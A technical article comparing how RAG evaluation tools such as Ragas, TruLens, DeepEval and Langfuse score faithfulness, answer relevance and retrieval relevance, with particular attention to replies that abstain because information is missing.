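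That advantage is probably larger in *A Tool for Anonymized Clinical Knowledge Retrieval and Speaker Interaction Analysis* (2026), which calls its score "answer relevancy" and describes its measures as aligned with Ragas. It computes the cosine similarity between the question and the reply, without the generated questions. "The firm spent money on research" could therefore score higher than "6 million euros", although it doesn't answer the question.

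The score also depends on the embedding model. Es and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, while the example in the current documentation uses a newer model, text-embedding-3-small. Some embedding models give higher similarity scores than others, even to unrelated sentences, so switching models may raise or lower the average without any change in the replies. *Relevance Isn't All You Need* (2025) similarly argues that a score of 0.8 on BERTScore, another measure built on embeddings, doesn't correspond to any intuitive level of quality. A Ragas score is most useful for comparing replies to the same questions, graded with the same models, and is much harder to interpret by itself.

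### Correctness, completeness and helpfulness

*Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) distinguishes whether everything in a reply is correct, whether the reply contains all the expected information, and whether everything in it relates to the question. Only the last is close to answer relevance.

Correctness is whether the reply is true. Reply (c), "Revenue was 55 million euros", is relevant to a question about revenue but incorrect. The reply about 310 employees is true, but it doesn't address a question about research. Ragas' *Answer Relevance* refers developers to a separate score for correctness, `answer_correctness`, which compares the reply with a known answer.

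Completeness is harder to separate, because Es and colleagues wanted answer relevance to penalize incomplete replies. It can do so when the question shows what is missing, as with the location and capital of France. But suppose a user asks which countries a firm sells in, and the reply names only two of the five. Without the documents or a reference answer, a judge can't tell that the list is too short, so the reply could get top marks from all four tools.

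*SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025) describes a competition for RAG systems that made this separation in its scoring. The organizers measured coverage (how much of the vital information in the reference answer the reply contains) and relatedness (how many of the reply's vital claims relate to the question). They combined the two with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low. A reply with a coverage of 0.4 and a relatedness of 1 would get 2 × 0.4 × 1 / (0.4 + 1), or about 0.57.

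A reply is helpful if the user can do something with it. If a customer asks "Can I export my usage data?", the reply "Yes" may be relevant, correct and complete, but the customer probably also wants to know how. TruLens' *Feedback Template Reference* lists separate scorers for relevance, correctness and helpfulness. *From Issues to Insights* (2026), which tested explanations of software, also scored helpfulness separately from correctness, because a correct answer may be useless. But its helpfulness score measures whether the answer directly addresses the query, which would count as answer relevance in most other tools.

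Two teams in the 2025 competition defined "relevance" incompatibly. The judge prompt in *RAGtifier* (2025) defines it as the portion of the reply that directly addresses the question, whether or not it is correct. The judge prompt in *RMIT-ADM+S at the SIGIR 2025 LiveRAG Challenge* (2025) combines relevance and correctness into one criterion and includes a reference answer if one is available. Reply (c) could be fully relevant by the RAGtifier definition, but the RMIT prompt gives its top grade only to replies that answer the question correctly.

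## Retrieval relevance: whether the retrieved text bears on the question

Retrieval relevance is a score for the retrieved passages alone, whereas faithfulness and answer relevance are scores for the reply. Replies (a), (b) and (e) in the example answer the same question from the same page, so they all get the same retrieval relevance score. Some tools calculate what share of the retrieved text is relevant, and others have a judge rate the text on a short scale.

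### Shares and ratings

Es and colleagues wanted the context to contain only what the question requires, because long passages cost more to process and models make poorer use of them, especially of information in the middle. Their judge copies out the sentences that could help answer the question, and the score is

CR = extracted sentences / all sentences in the context

If the judge finds no relevant sentences, or concludes that the context can't answer the question, it has to return "Insufficient Information" instead. The numerator is then 0, so the score is 0.

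Suppose the example page has 20 sentences, one of which gives the revenue. The score is 1/20 = 0.05 for Question 2, about revenue, and 0 for Question 1, about research spending. The two scores are almost the same, even though the page fully answers Question 2 and can't answer Question 1.

Ragas has since replaced this formula. Ragas' *Nvidia Metrics* describes a version in which a judge rates the whole context twice, using two differently worded prompts, as not relevant (0), partially relevant (1) or completely relevant (2). Ragas divides each rating by 2 and averages the results, so ratings of 1 and 2 give 0.75. Ragas' makers say this takes less computation and is less prone to errors about where sentences begin and end. Es and colleagues had also found that ChatGPT often struggled to pick out the crucial sentences, especially in long contexts.

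The makers write that the new version keeps the old one's core objective, but it seems to measure something different. A judge would probably rate a page completely relevant to Question 2 if it states the revenue, so the score would rise from 0.05 to 1. The old formula was meant to penalize the other 19 sentences, but they might no longer affect the score.

In DeepEval's *Contextual Relevancy*, a language model extracts every statement in the context, and the score is still the share of those statements that are relevant. According to the documentation, the score can be low even if the retriever found the right passage, because irrelevant text around the passage lowers it.

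TruLens uses a scale from 0 to 3. When the user has asked a question, the prompt that Snowflake published defines the ratings roughly as follows:

- 0: the passage has no relevance.
- 1: it has some slightly related information, but not enough to answer.
- 2: it has some relevant information, but still not enough to answer.
- 3: it has information that can answer the question.

Only a score of 3 means the passage can answer the question. But when Snowflake tested this judge, it followed a convention from search-engine research and counted both 2 and 3 as relevant. A developer who used the same cut-off would count some passages as successes even though they can't answer the question.

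TruLens also rates each passage separately. If a user asks how much revenue grew, and one passage gives the 2024 figure and another the 2025 figure, each should get a 2, although together they are enough to answer the question.

### Contextual precision and contextual recall

Two further scores compare the passages with a reference answer. Contextual precision measures whether the retriever ranks useful passages above useless ones. In DeepEval's *Contextual Precision*, a judge decides whether each passage is useful for arriving at the reference answer, and the score is

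contextual precision = (1/R) × [r₁ × (u₁/1) + r₂ × (u₂/2) + … + r_n × (u_n/n)]

where R is the number of useful passages, r_k is 1 if the passage in position k is useful and 0 if not, and u_k is the number of useful passages in the first k positions. If the first and third of three passages are useful, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. If the second and third are useful, it is (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58. DeepEval's reason for rewarding early positions is that language models tend to pay more attention to the passages that come first.

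The name "context precision" is a little misleading, because useless passages at the end of the list don't lower the score. In an example from Ragas' *Context Precision*, the user asks where the Eiffel Tower is, and the retriever fetches one passage about the tower and one about the Brandenburg Gate. The score is 1 if the Eiffel Tower passage comes first and 0.5 if it comes second.

Contextual recall measures how much of the reference answer the retriever found. DeepEval's *Contextual Recall* describes how a language model splits the reference answer into statements and checks whether each can be attributed to the context:

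contextual recall = attributable statements / all statements in the reference answer

If the reference is "Revenue was 40 million euros, up from 36 million in 2024" and the retrieved page gives only the first figure, the score is 0.5. DeepEval describes a high score as a sign that the retriever captures all the relevant information in the collection. But the formula only checks the retrieved text against the reference answer, so if the person who wrote that answer overlooked a correction in an appendix, a retriever that misses the correction can still score 1.

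Both scores need the reference answer because, according to DeepEval, it establishes what the context should contain. Ragas also has a version of contextual precision that compares the passages with the system's own reply instead. This version works on live traffic, but it doesn't test the retriever separately, since a different reply could change the score for the same passages.

The table shows what each score should be if the retriever fetches only the 20-sentence page. These values apply if each sentence makes one statement and the reference answer to Question 1 is "The report does not state research spending."

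| Score | Reference answer needed? | Question 1 (page is silent) | Question 2 (page has the answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ragas, original formula | no | 0 | 0.05 |
| Ragas, current rating | no | between 0 and 0.5 | probably 1 |
| TruLens (0 to 3) | no | 1 or 2 | 3 |
| DeepEval contextual relevancy | no | 0, or slightly more | about 0.05 |
| Contextual precision | yes | 0/0 | 1 |
| Contextual recall | yes | probably 0 | 1 |

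Contextual precision has no defined value for Question 1, because no passage is useful and R is 0. Ragas probably returns 0 in this case. Its documentation shows perfect scores as 0.9999999999, which suggests it adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

### On the topic, but not enough to answer

A judge might call the example page partially relevant to Question 1 because it is about the right firm and the right year, but nobody could work out the research budget from it. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, argue that this is why relevance alone is the wrong thing to measure. Their example is a question about which laboratory housed Room 404, the supposed origin of the "Page Not Found" error code. A passage explaining what a 404 error is and why it occurs is highly relevant, but it doesn't name the laboratory.

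They were summarizing *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which defined a stricter standard. A context is sufficient if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in it. "Plausible" means that the answer is of the right kind, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace. Nobody has to know the answer beforehand, and it doesn't have to be true. If the firm's report misprinted its revenue as 55 million euros, the page would still be sufficient for Question 2.

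The standard allows a reader to combine facts but not to guess the connections between them. Knowing that Bob's mother was born in New York isn't enough to tell where Bob was born. It would be enough if the context also stated that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. A context that is inconclusive or contradicts itself is also insufficient. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille would establish that the country is France.

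People labelled 115 question-context pairs by this standard, without using reference answers or model replies. The researchers chose hard cases, in which an insufficient context often mentioned the person or thing in the question. They then gave the same task to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which listed the smaller questions that needed settling, answered them, and gave a verdict of 1 or 0. Its verdicts matched the human labels 93% of the time.

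This automatic judge then labelled larger sets of test questions. One set, Musique, supplies 20 passages with each question. The researchers used only questions that Musique's makers had classed as answerable, but the judge found the context insufficient for 55.4% of these questions. A benchmark's "answerable" label therefore does not always mean that a model could have answered from the text.

The researchers also recorded what five models did with the human-labelled questions. The context was insufficient for about 52 of them:

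| Model | Abstained | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 73.1% | 19.2% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 15.4% | 23.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 55.8% | 34.6% | 9.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.8% | 36.5% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.0% | 40.4% | 9.6% |

These models date from 2024, and the prompt may have made them look worse than they were. The published prompt included instructions to use only the search results and to end with "The answer is:", but no option to decline to answer. A system clearly instructed to say when information is missing might abstain more.

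Context that is on topic but insufficient may be worse than no context. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly with no context and 66.1% incorrectly with insufficient context. The second figure covers only the questions with insufficient context, which may have been harder, so the context probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

Even when the context was insufficient, the three strongest models answered between a third and three-fifths of questions correctly on the larger sets. Some were yes/no questions that a model could get right by guessing, and some asked for facts that it had learned in training. In other cases the context supplied one fact and the model had learned the rest. A sufficiency label therefore describes the text the model received and can't replace a check of the reply.

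The retrieval judge in *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026)eva​luates sufficiency directly. It receives the question and the documents, and returns "Yes" if the documents are sufficient to answer the question and "No" otherwise. On one set of questions, it returned "Yes" for 77% of successful retrievals and 17–19% of failed ones. The researchers counted a retrieval as successful only if it included every paragraph labelled relevant, so some of the "Yes" verdicts on failed retrievals may have been correct because the documents were sufficient without the missing paragraph.

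Databricks offers separate judges for relevance and sufficiency. The relevance judge needs no known answer (*Built-in LLM judges*), but the sufficiency judge needs an expected response or a list of expected facts (*Context Sufficiency judge & scorer*). The sufficiency judge therefore checks whether the context contains particular information, while the judge that Joren and colleagues used checks whether it contains any plausible answer. If the page misprinted the revenue, the Databricks sufficiency judge should rate the context insufficient, and the judge that Joren and colleagues used should rate it sufficient.

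### Missing from the passages, the collection or the world

"The information is missing" can mean three different things:

| Missing from | Example | How someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| the retrieved passages | The figure is on page 90, but the retriever fetched page 12. | Read the passages. |
| the whole collection | The firm knows its research spending but left it out of every document in the collection. | Search all the documents. |
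| the world | The firm never recorded research as a separate cost, so no figure exists. | Ask the firm; a search can't settle it. |

All the reference-free scores in this section concern the first meaning, because the judge receives only the passages. Users probably care more about the other two. For example, someone trying to find a firm's research budget needs to know whether to keep looking, and where.

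Reply (d), "The report does not state revenue", is a needless abstention in the original example. If the retriever had missed the revenue page and fetched one about the firm's offices, the same reply would be a correct abstention. But it would still be false, because the report does state revenue, and a user who believed it might conclude that the firm keeps the figure secret. "The passages I found do not state revenue" would be both a correct abstention and a true statement.

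The experiment by von Däniken and colleagues shows how much the first two meanings can differ. They built a collection of 1.7 million paragraphs from all the documents relevant to their questions, so information was missing only when the retriever failed to find it. On questions that required two paragraphs, one retriever found both only 15% of the time. A system that replied "The collection does not contain the answer" would have been wrong every time, even though the five passages it retrieved often lacked the answer.

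### Why a low score is ambiguous

Suppose a user asks Question 1 and the retriever fetches the page with revenue and employee numbers. In one firm's collection, no document gives research spending, and this page is the closest match. In another firm's collection, the figure is on page 90 and the retriever missed it. The retriever did as well as any could in the first case and failed in the second, but a reference-free judge receives the same question and page in both, so it has no basis for scoring them differently.

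The tools' advice generally assumes the retriever is at fault. Snowflake treats low context relevance as a sign of poor retrieval and recommends working on the retriever. DeepEval suggests fetching fewer passages and cutting documents into smaller pieces. If the collection has no answer, this may raise the score by removing irrelevant text, but the user still won't get an answer. And if the answer was in the passage ranked eleventh and the system fetched ten, fetching fewer makes the model even less likely to see it.

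Average scores have the same problem. If the collection has no answer to 30 of 100 questions, even a perfect retriever can supply sufficient context for at most 70. Two retrievers tested on the same questions have the same ceiling, so a developer can still compare them. Comparing scores on live traffic from month to month is riskier, because a drop could mean only that users have started asking about things the documents don't cover.

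A reference answer helps if its author searched the whole collection. If the author found the answer there, low contextual recall means the retriever missed something. Recall doesn't help when the correct reference is "The documents do not contain the answer", because no passage is likely to contain that statement, and a judge that follows the instructions literally would give a perfect retriever 0. The developer has to treat such a reference as a label that the answer is missing and leave those questions out of the recall average.

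### When retrieval returns nothing

Many retrievers always return the closest passages, however poor the match, but a database query can return nothing. For example, if someone asks which customers in Portugal have overdue invoices, the query may find no matching rows.

When a system retrieves nothing, scores calculated as a share are undefined. An empty context has no sentences or statements, so the original Ragas score and DeepEval's contextual relevancy both become 0/0. TruLens has no passages to rate. A judge that rates the whole context could still return a number, probably 0, since an empty text isn't relevant to anything. A tool's developers therefore have to choose whether to return 0, return 1, report an error or leave the question out. If 80 questions average 0.9 and 20 more retrieve nothing, the overall score is 0.72 if the empty results count as 0, 0.90 if the tool leaves them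 out, and 0.92 if they count as 1.

How a developer logs the search can also determine whether a tool scores the reply at all. Databricks' RetrievalGroundedness judge, which checks replies against retrieved text, requires a record of the system's steps with at least one labelled as retrieval. A database query logged under another label wouldn't count.

None of these conventions fits the overdue invoices well, because the empty result may be the answer. If the query was correct and the records are complete, "No customers in Portugal have overdue invoices" is true and useful, and the retriever worked correctly. But the result would also be empty if the program searched for "Portugal" in a column that uses the code "PT", or if nobody loaded the Portuguese accounts into the database. A judge that receives only the question and an empty context can't distinguish these cases.

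A developer can include the query and the number of matching rows in the judge's context. The context would then show that the program searched for overdue invoices with the country set to "Portugal" and found no rows. It might still not show that the database uses "PT", but the judge could check that the query matches the question and compare the reply with this text.

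## What each score gives to a reply that says the information is missing

Under the TruLens prompts that Snowflake published in January 2025, the reply "I don't know" gets the highest possible score for groundedness and the lowest for answer relevance. In Ragas, the same reply can get 0 for both faithfulness and answer relevance, or no faithfulness score. DeepEval probably gives full marks on both to reply (a), which correctly declines to answer the question about research spending.

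The table covers the three example replies that contain an abstention: (a); (d), which needlessly abstains about revenue; and (e), which adds the revenue figure to (a). It shows TruLens' 0-to-3 scores and Langfuse's yes-or-no scores on a scale from 0 to 1. "Documented" means that a published prompt, program or test covers "I don't know" or a similar reply. "Inferred" means that the score follows from the tool's formula and instructions if the judge applies them literally. Retrieval relevance has no row because it doesn't depend on the reply.

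| Score | (a) correct abstention | (d) needless abstention | (e) correct abstention plus revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, TruLens | 1 (documented) | 1 (documented) | 1 (inferred) |
| Faithfulness, Langfuse | 1 (documented) | 1 (documented) | 1 (inferred) |
| Faithfulness, Ragas | 0 or missing (documented) | 0 or missing (documented) | 0.5 or 1 (inferred) |
| Faithfulness, DeepEval by default | 1 (inferred) | 0 (inferred) | 1 (inferred) |
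| Faithfulness, DeepEval with `penalize_ambiguous_claims` | 0 or 1 (inferred) | 0 (inferred) | 0.5 or 1 (inferred) |
| Answer relevance, TruLens | 0 (documented) | 0 (documented) | 0 (inferred) |
| Answer relevance, Langfuse | 0 (documented) | 0 (documented) | 0 (inferred) |
| Answer relevance, Ragas | 0 (documented) | 0 (documented) | 0 or fairly high (inferred) |
| Answer relevance, DeepEval | 1 (inferred) | 1 (inferred) | 0.5 (inferred) |

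### Faithfulness: exempting the abstention or checking it

The TruLens judge receives the whole context and one statement from the reply at a time. It describes the evidence for the statement, or writes "NOTHING FOUND" if nothing in the context matches. If the statement is an abstention, the judge writes "ABSTENTION" instead and gives it the maximum score of 3. The reason given in the prompt is that admissions of doubt or of not knowing should count as "the most overlap" with the source. But "I don't know" has no literal overlap with a page about revenue and staff. In effect, the developers decided not to penalize abstentions and wrote that decision into a scale meant to measure overlap.

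The earlier step that removes claims with no factual content may prevent this rule from applying. If it removes "I don't know", the judge has nothing to score, and Snowflake's description doesn't specify a score for that case.

It is also unclear whether TruLens still uses these prompts. Its template reference still lists groundedness and answer relevance, along with a template called "answerability", but doesn't print the wording of the two older prompts. A developer who relies on the scores in the table should check the prompts in the installed version.

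Langfuse also exempts abstentions, but does so when the judge extracts the claims. Under its faithfulness guide, the judge does not count hedges, questions or statements of inability, such as "I could not find this in the documentation", as claims. According to the guide, counting them would punish "exactly the honest behavior you want". Reply (a) therefore has no claims, and the program returns 1.0 with the comment "No factual claims made". Reply (e) has one claim, the revenue figure, which the page supports, so it also gets 1.

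Ragas, which Es and colleagues created, has no such exemption. In version 0.3, the prompt for splitting a reply into statements has only one example, a short biography of Einstein, so the model has no guidance on abstentions. The judge then passes only statements that "can be directly inferred" from the context. "I don't have that information" is a statement about the system, and nobody could infer it from a page about a firm's revenue. Mohammadi found that version 0.4.3 counted this sentence as unsupported.

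Reply (a) might do better because "The report does not state research spending" is a claim about the page, which a judge can confirm by reading it. But one of the prompt's examples could mislead the judge. In that example, the statement that a student called John has a part-time job gets a 0 because "There is no information given in the context" about a job. A judge could give reply (a) a 0 with nearly the same explanation, that the context has no information about research spending, even though that explanation shows the reply is correct.

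DeepEval's contradiction rule needs no exemption for (a), because nothing on the page contradicts the claim that research spending is missing. The judge works from a list of facts extracted from the context, which is unlikely to mention what the page leaves out. It would therefore probably mark the claim "idk", the verdict for a claim it can't settle. (a) would then score 1 by default, or 0 if the developer has switched on `penalize_ambiguous_claims`. If the judge inferred that the information is missing, it could mark the claim "yes", which gives 1 under either setting.

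The same rule should catch (d), because the list includes revenue of 40 million euros, which conflicts with the claim that the report does not state revenue. DeepEval's default is therefore the only faithfulness score in the table that clearly separates the needless abstention from the correct one, but it is also the one that gives full marks to the invented research budget in (b).

However, this separation can easily fail. DeepEval lets developers limit how many facts the model extracts, in order of importance, and if the revenue figure is left out, no extracted fact contradicts (d). A system could also avoid the penalty by replying "I don't know the firm's revenue", which is compatible with any page because it describes the system instead of the report.

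### When a reply contains no claims

If the model extracts no claims from a reply, the faithfulness formula becomes 0/0, as the retrieval relevance formula does when the context is empty. Langfuse then returns a faithfulness score of 1, while Ragas records a missing value, shown in the results as "NaN" (not a number).

Some users were surprised to get nan (not a number) as a faithfulness score. aldrinjenson (2024), in *Getting nan(not a number) when evaluating faithfulness*, reported that it usually appeared when a question asked about something the documents didn't contain. One of the tool's developers replied that this was deliberate. If someone asks where Einstein was born and the system replies "sorry not possible", the reply isn't unfaithful, so the developers thought it wrong to score it.

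The prompt that Ragas used at the time had an example of such a reply. The question was whether Hitler and Mussolini had the same nationality, the reply was "Sorry, I can't provide answer to that question", and the correct output was an empty list of statements. Version 0.3 no longer has that example. Without it, a model seems more likely to turn an abstention into a statement, which the judge can then mark as unsupported. The score for the same reply could therefore have changed from a missing value to 0 between versions, even though the formula stayed the same.

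The newer prompt also encourages the model to expand short replies into full statements. When the question was whether water freezes at 100 degrees and the reply was "No", a model using this prompt produced the statement that water does not freeze at 100 degrees. Similarly, "Not stated" in reply to Question 1 could become "The firm's research spending is not stated", which the judge can mark as a claim.

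Ragas' current documentation still describes the older outcome, a missing value, as a possibility. Its *Introduction* lists two reasons for a missing value. Scoring the faithfulness of "I don't know" might not be appropriate, or the judge's output might not be in a format that the program can read.

That second reason makes missing values hard to interpret. Several people in the discussion that aldrinjenson started got them for ordinary answers that the context supported. One of them recorded the output of GPT-3.5, which had extracted the correct statement but then invented more questions and answers until it reached its length limit. A developer who counts missing values to measure how often a system abstains would count such malfunctions too.

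DeepEval's documentation gives no rule for scoring a reply without claims, though such a case can arise. Its example of a custom extraction prompt returns an empty list for the sentence "CNN claims that the sun is 3 times smaller than earth." That sentence is about what a source claims, and a model might also extract nothing from a sentence about what a report doesn't state. A developer would have to read the code, or test it with a reply such as "I don't know", to find out the score.

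A system that answers 60 questions with an average faithfulness of 0.9 and abstains on another 40 scores 0.94 overall if each abstention counts as 1, 0.54 if each counts as 0, and 0.90 if the tool leaves abstentions out. The 0.90 describes only 60 of the 100 replies. NVIDIA's *RAG Evaluation Metrics* shows results with a `nan_count` field alongside the mean, so a reader can at least see how many replies have no score.

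### Answer relevance and the "noncommittal" flag

Generating a question from the reply and comparing it with the user's question, as Ragas does, works poorly for abstentions. Given the reply "I don't know how much the firm spent on research", a model would probably generate the question "How much did the firm spend on research?" That almost exactly matches what the user asked, so a reply without an answer would score about as high as a good one.

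Ragas deals with this by adding a flag. In the request that generates a question, the model also has to decide whether the reply is "noncommittal", which the prompt defines as "evasive, vague, or ambiguous". The prompt gives "I don't know" and "I'm not sure" as examples. The score then becomes

AR = mean similarity × c

where c is 0 if the model has flagged the reply every time and 1 otherwise. As the model generates three questions by default, it also makes three decisions about the flag. Ragas sets the score to 0 only if all three decisions are "noncommittal".

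The flags either set the score to 0 or leave it unchanged. If the generated questions have an average similarity of 0.9 to the real one, a reply flagged all three times scores 0, and a reply flagged twice scores 0.9. Suppose the model flags a borderline reply 80% of the time, and each decision is independent. The chance of three flags is 0.8³, or about 51%, so the same reply would score 0 in about half of all runs and 0.9 in the rest. In practice the decisions are probably correlated, since the same model makes them about the same text, and the score would then change less often between runs.

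A judge that follows the full example in the prompt would flag reply (a) as noncommittal. The reply in that example names the information it lacks (the main feature of a smartphone invented in 2023) and explains why it lacks it, yet the example flags it as noncommittal. A judge that follows the prompt's definition might not flag (a), because (a) states precisely what is missing and from where.

Reply (e) is harder still, because the revenue figure is a definite statement. If the model leaves out the flag even once, the reply's score is the average similarity of the generated questions. Some of those questions would be about revenue, so the score would be lower than for a direct answer, but it could still be well above 0. An abstaining system could raise its score by adding a fact the user didn't ask for.

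Developers may not know that the flag exists, because the Ragas page on this score gives the formula for the average similarity but leaves out the flag. Langfuse mentions the flag in a guide to its own competing method.

TruLens and Langfuse instruct their judges to fail abstentions. The TruLens prompt gives 0 to replies that "intentionally do not answer the question", including "I don't know" and refusals. So (a) gets the same score as a reply about a different subject or one that the judge considers confidently false. Langfuse counts a refusal, deflection or "I don't know" as not relevant "even if refusing was appropriate".

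Langfuse's judge also separately scores whether the reply was a refusal. Reply (a) gets 0 for relevance and 1 for refusal, so a developer can distinguish it from an irrelevant answer. But reply (d) gets the same two scores. The refusal score also covers deflections and replies such as "I can't help with that", so a rise in the refusal rate shows only that the system is declining to answer more often.

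### Judges with no instructions about abstentions

DeepEval scores the share of statements that are relevant, and its documentation has no separate rule for abstentions. Reply (a) makes one statement, about research spending, which is what the user asked about. A judge could reasonably call the statement relevant and give the reply 1. It could also call the statement irrelevant because the user wanted an amount. Without an instruction, the score depends on the judge model.

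If the judge accepts the abstention, (e) gets 0.5 because the revenue figure is irrelevant. DeepEval would then rank (a) above (e), whereas Ragas might do the reverse.

The first version of Ragas had no flag and worked much like a judge without instructions. From reply (a), it might have generated "How much did the firm spend on research?" or "Does the report state research spending?" Both are close to the user's question, so the score would have been high. The flag changed that score to 0, and a developer who compares results from before and after the change could mistake the drop for a change in the system.

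These scores differ because "addresses the question" can reasonably mean either responding to the question or giving the information it asks for. If someone asks for the research budget and is told that the report doesn't give it, the reply does the first but not the second. A one-line instruction to the judge is enough to settle which meaning applies, and it can move a correct abstention from one end of the scale to the other.

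### Abstentions with a guess attached

A system can express doubt and still give an answer, as in "I'm not certain, but research spending was 6 million euros." The figure is as unsupported as it was in reply (b), and the user still can't tell where it came from.

A reply that hedges and gives an invented figure in the same sentence could get full marks for groundedness in TruLens. The prompt gives the maximum score to "statements of doubt", and TruLens can split a reply into claims by sentence, without using a language model. The judge would then receive the hedge and the figure as one statement, which it might classify as an abstention. The prompt also warns against giving high scores without clear evidence, so another judge might give the same statement 0.

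Langfuse's rule is safer in this case because it excludes only the hedge. If the judge separates the hedge from the figure, the figure remains as a claim that the page doesn't support, and the score is 0. Mohammadi removed the ambiguity by telling his judge that a hedge does not cancel a claim. Under his rules, "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" makes a claim about X.

### A test with partly covered questions

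Mohammadi's November 2026 study is a rare test of how Ragas handles replies that answer part of a question and abstain on the rest. In one of its three-part questions, a student asks an admissions assistant whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English test score the course requires, and whether an average of 70% is enough. If the assistant's material covers only the first two parts, it should answer those and say that it can't answer the third.

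Mohammadi wrote five such questions, about UK immigration, studying abroad and software tools. For each question, he prepared six versions of the material. Three versions cover one part each, one covers the first and second parts, one covers the first and third, and one covers all three parts. This gives 30 cases, with 50 parts that the material covers and 40 that it doesn't.

He designed the incomplete versions to lead a model to guess. For a question about the visa health surcharge, one version states that applicants must pay it and that family members have the same healthcare entitlement as the main applicant, but not what the surcharge pays for. A model could easily conclude that healthcare is free for the whole family once the applicant pays.

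Two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, answered every case five times. When the prompt simply presented the material as a reference, they made unsupported claims about 71% and 90%, respectively, of the parts the material did not cover. When Mohammadi added a sentence telling them to answer only from the material and to say so if it did not cover a part, the rates fell to 0% and 6%.

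The Ragas faithfulness score might hardly improve when a system says that information is missing instead of inventing an answer. Suppose a reply makes two supported claims and invents an answer to the third part of the question. It scores 2/3, or 0.67. If the system instead writes "I don't have that information" for the third part, and the judge counts this as an unsupported claim, the reply still scores 0.67.

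Mohammadi tested Ragas on 20 replies from earlier runs. He had labelled them by hand and found at least one unsupported claim in 15. The judge he wrote for the study, which accepts abstentions on uncovered parts, agreed with his labels on 19 of the 20 replies. He took a Ragas score below 1 to mean that a reply had an unsupported claim, and by that standard Ragas agreed with him on 15.

Even 15 out of 20 overstates how well Ragas did. It scored every reply below 1, so it agreed with him only on the 15 replies that did contain an unsupported claim. A program that flagged every reply without reading it would also have got 15.

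This is a very small test. One person wrote the cases, set the rules and labelled the replies, and only five of the replies were clean. Mohammadi doesn't report how much of the loss in the Ragas scores came from abstentions and how much from advice or sums. The result is good evidence that Ragas can lower a reply's score for an honest "I don't have that information", since this happened in a recent version. We can't infer much from it about how often that happens in ordinary use, where many replies contain no abstention.

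### The same mark for correct and needless abstentions

Telling a system to be careful can make it abstain needlessly. In Mohammadi's study, the added sentence raised the share of covered parts that Llama declined to answer from 1% to 7%, while Claude Haiku declined none. A developer would want a score to fall when this happens, but most of the rules above give (d) the same mark as (a).

For answer relevance this is unavoidable, because both replies name the item that the user asked about and the judge doesn't check the page.

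A faithfulness judge does have the page. But if TruLens' judge classifies (d) as an abstention, it gives the maximum score without having to check the page for a revenue figure, and Langfuse's judge drops (d) before it checks any claims. A system that replied "I don't know" to every question would therefore get perfect faithfulness scores from both, regardless of how good its retriever was.

These judges would have difficulty checking a bare "I don't know" even without the exemptions, because neither prompt includes the user's question. The page gives revenue and the number of employees, but the judge can't tell whether the user asked for one of those or for something else. Ragas does include the question when it splits the reply into statements, so a model could expand "I don't know" into "The firm's revenue is unknown". The judge that checks the statement against the page could then detect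 that it is wrong. It would still probably mark the equivalent statement about research spending as unsupported, so both abstentions would get 0.

Reply (d) is easier to check than "I don't know" because it names the document and the missing item. A developer can instruct the system to word its abstentions this way, and instruct the judge to treat them as claims about the context. Reply (a) should then pass and (d) should fail under either the support rule or the contradiction rule, as long as the judge searches the whole context for the missing item.

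## How well the judges have been checked against people

The scores above depend on the judge applying its instructions correctly. Researchers test this by having people grade the same material and comparing the results. Most published checks use questions that the documents can answer, so they provide little evidence about how well judges grade abstentions. The few that include abstentions have mixed results.

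### The first checks of the three scores

Es and colleagues tested the original Ragas in 2023 on 50 Wikipedia pages about recent events. ChatGPT wrote a question about each page, and the researchers prepared a better and a worse item for each score:

- **Faithfulness:** ChatGPT answered once with the page's introduction and once with no source.
- **Answer relevance:** ChatGPT answered once normally and once under an instruction to be incomplete.
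- **Context relevance:** The researchers padded the introduction with less relevant sentences, mostly from linked pages.

Ragas agreed with the human annotators on which item was better in 95% of comparisons for faithfulness, 78% for answer relevance and 70% for context relevance. Guessing would give 50%. When ChatGPT just rated each item from 0 to 10, agreement was only 72%, 52% and 63%, so the Ragas procedures helped.

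These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the judge was GPT-3.5 and Ragas has since replaced the context relevance formula and added the "noncommittal" flag. The test also had no cases where abstaining was correct, because every question had to be fully answerable from the page. ChatGPT may have abstained when it was given no source, since the events were more recent than its training data. But the page contained the answer, so annotators would have seen a needless abstention next to a proper reply.

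Snowflake tested the TruLens prompts in January 2025 with GPT-4o as the judge. It reported precision (the share of accepted items that were labelled good), recall (the share of items labelled good that the judge accepted) and F1 (the harmonic mean of the two). It also reported Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

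| Score | Test data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | LLM-AggreFact | 78% | 85% | 81% | 0.54 |
| Context relevance | TREC-DL | 51% | 87% | 64% | 0.48 |
| Answer relevance | HotpotQA | 99% | 66% | 79% | 0.61 |

The groundedness test is the most informative, with 11,000 examples from 11 collections of checked claims. In the context relevance test, about half of the passages that the judge accepted were ones that people had labelled not relevant.

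The 99% for answer relevance came from an easy test. Snowflake counted each question's known answer as relevant and made irrelevant replies by pairing questions with answers to other questions. If someone asks how much a firm spent on research, the irrelevant reply might be "Marie Curie". A judge can reject that because it has nothing to do with the question. Reply (a), "The report does not state research spending", is about what the user asked, so detecting a change of subject does not help a judge grade it.

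The HotpotQA test also had no "I don't know" replies, so its results can't show whether the judge follows the TruLens rule of scoring them 0. Snowflake's description of the other two datasets doesn't mention such replies.

### High agreement can hide failures on rare cases

Kappa is calculated as

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

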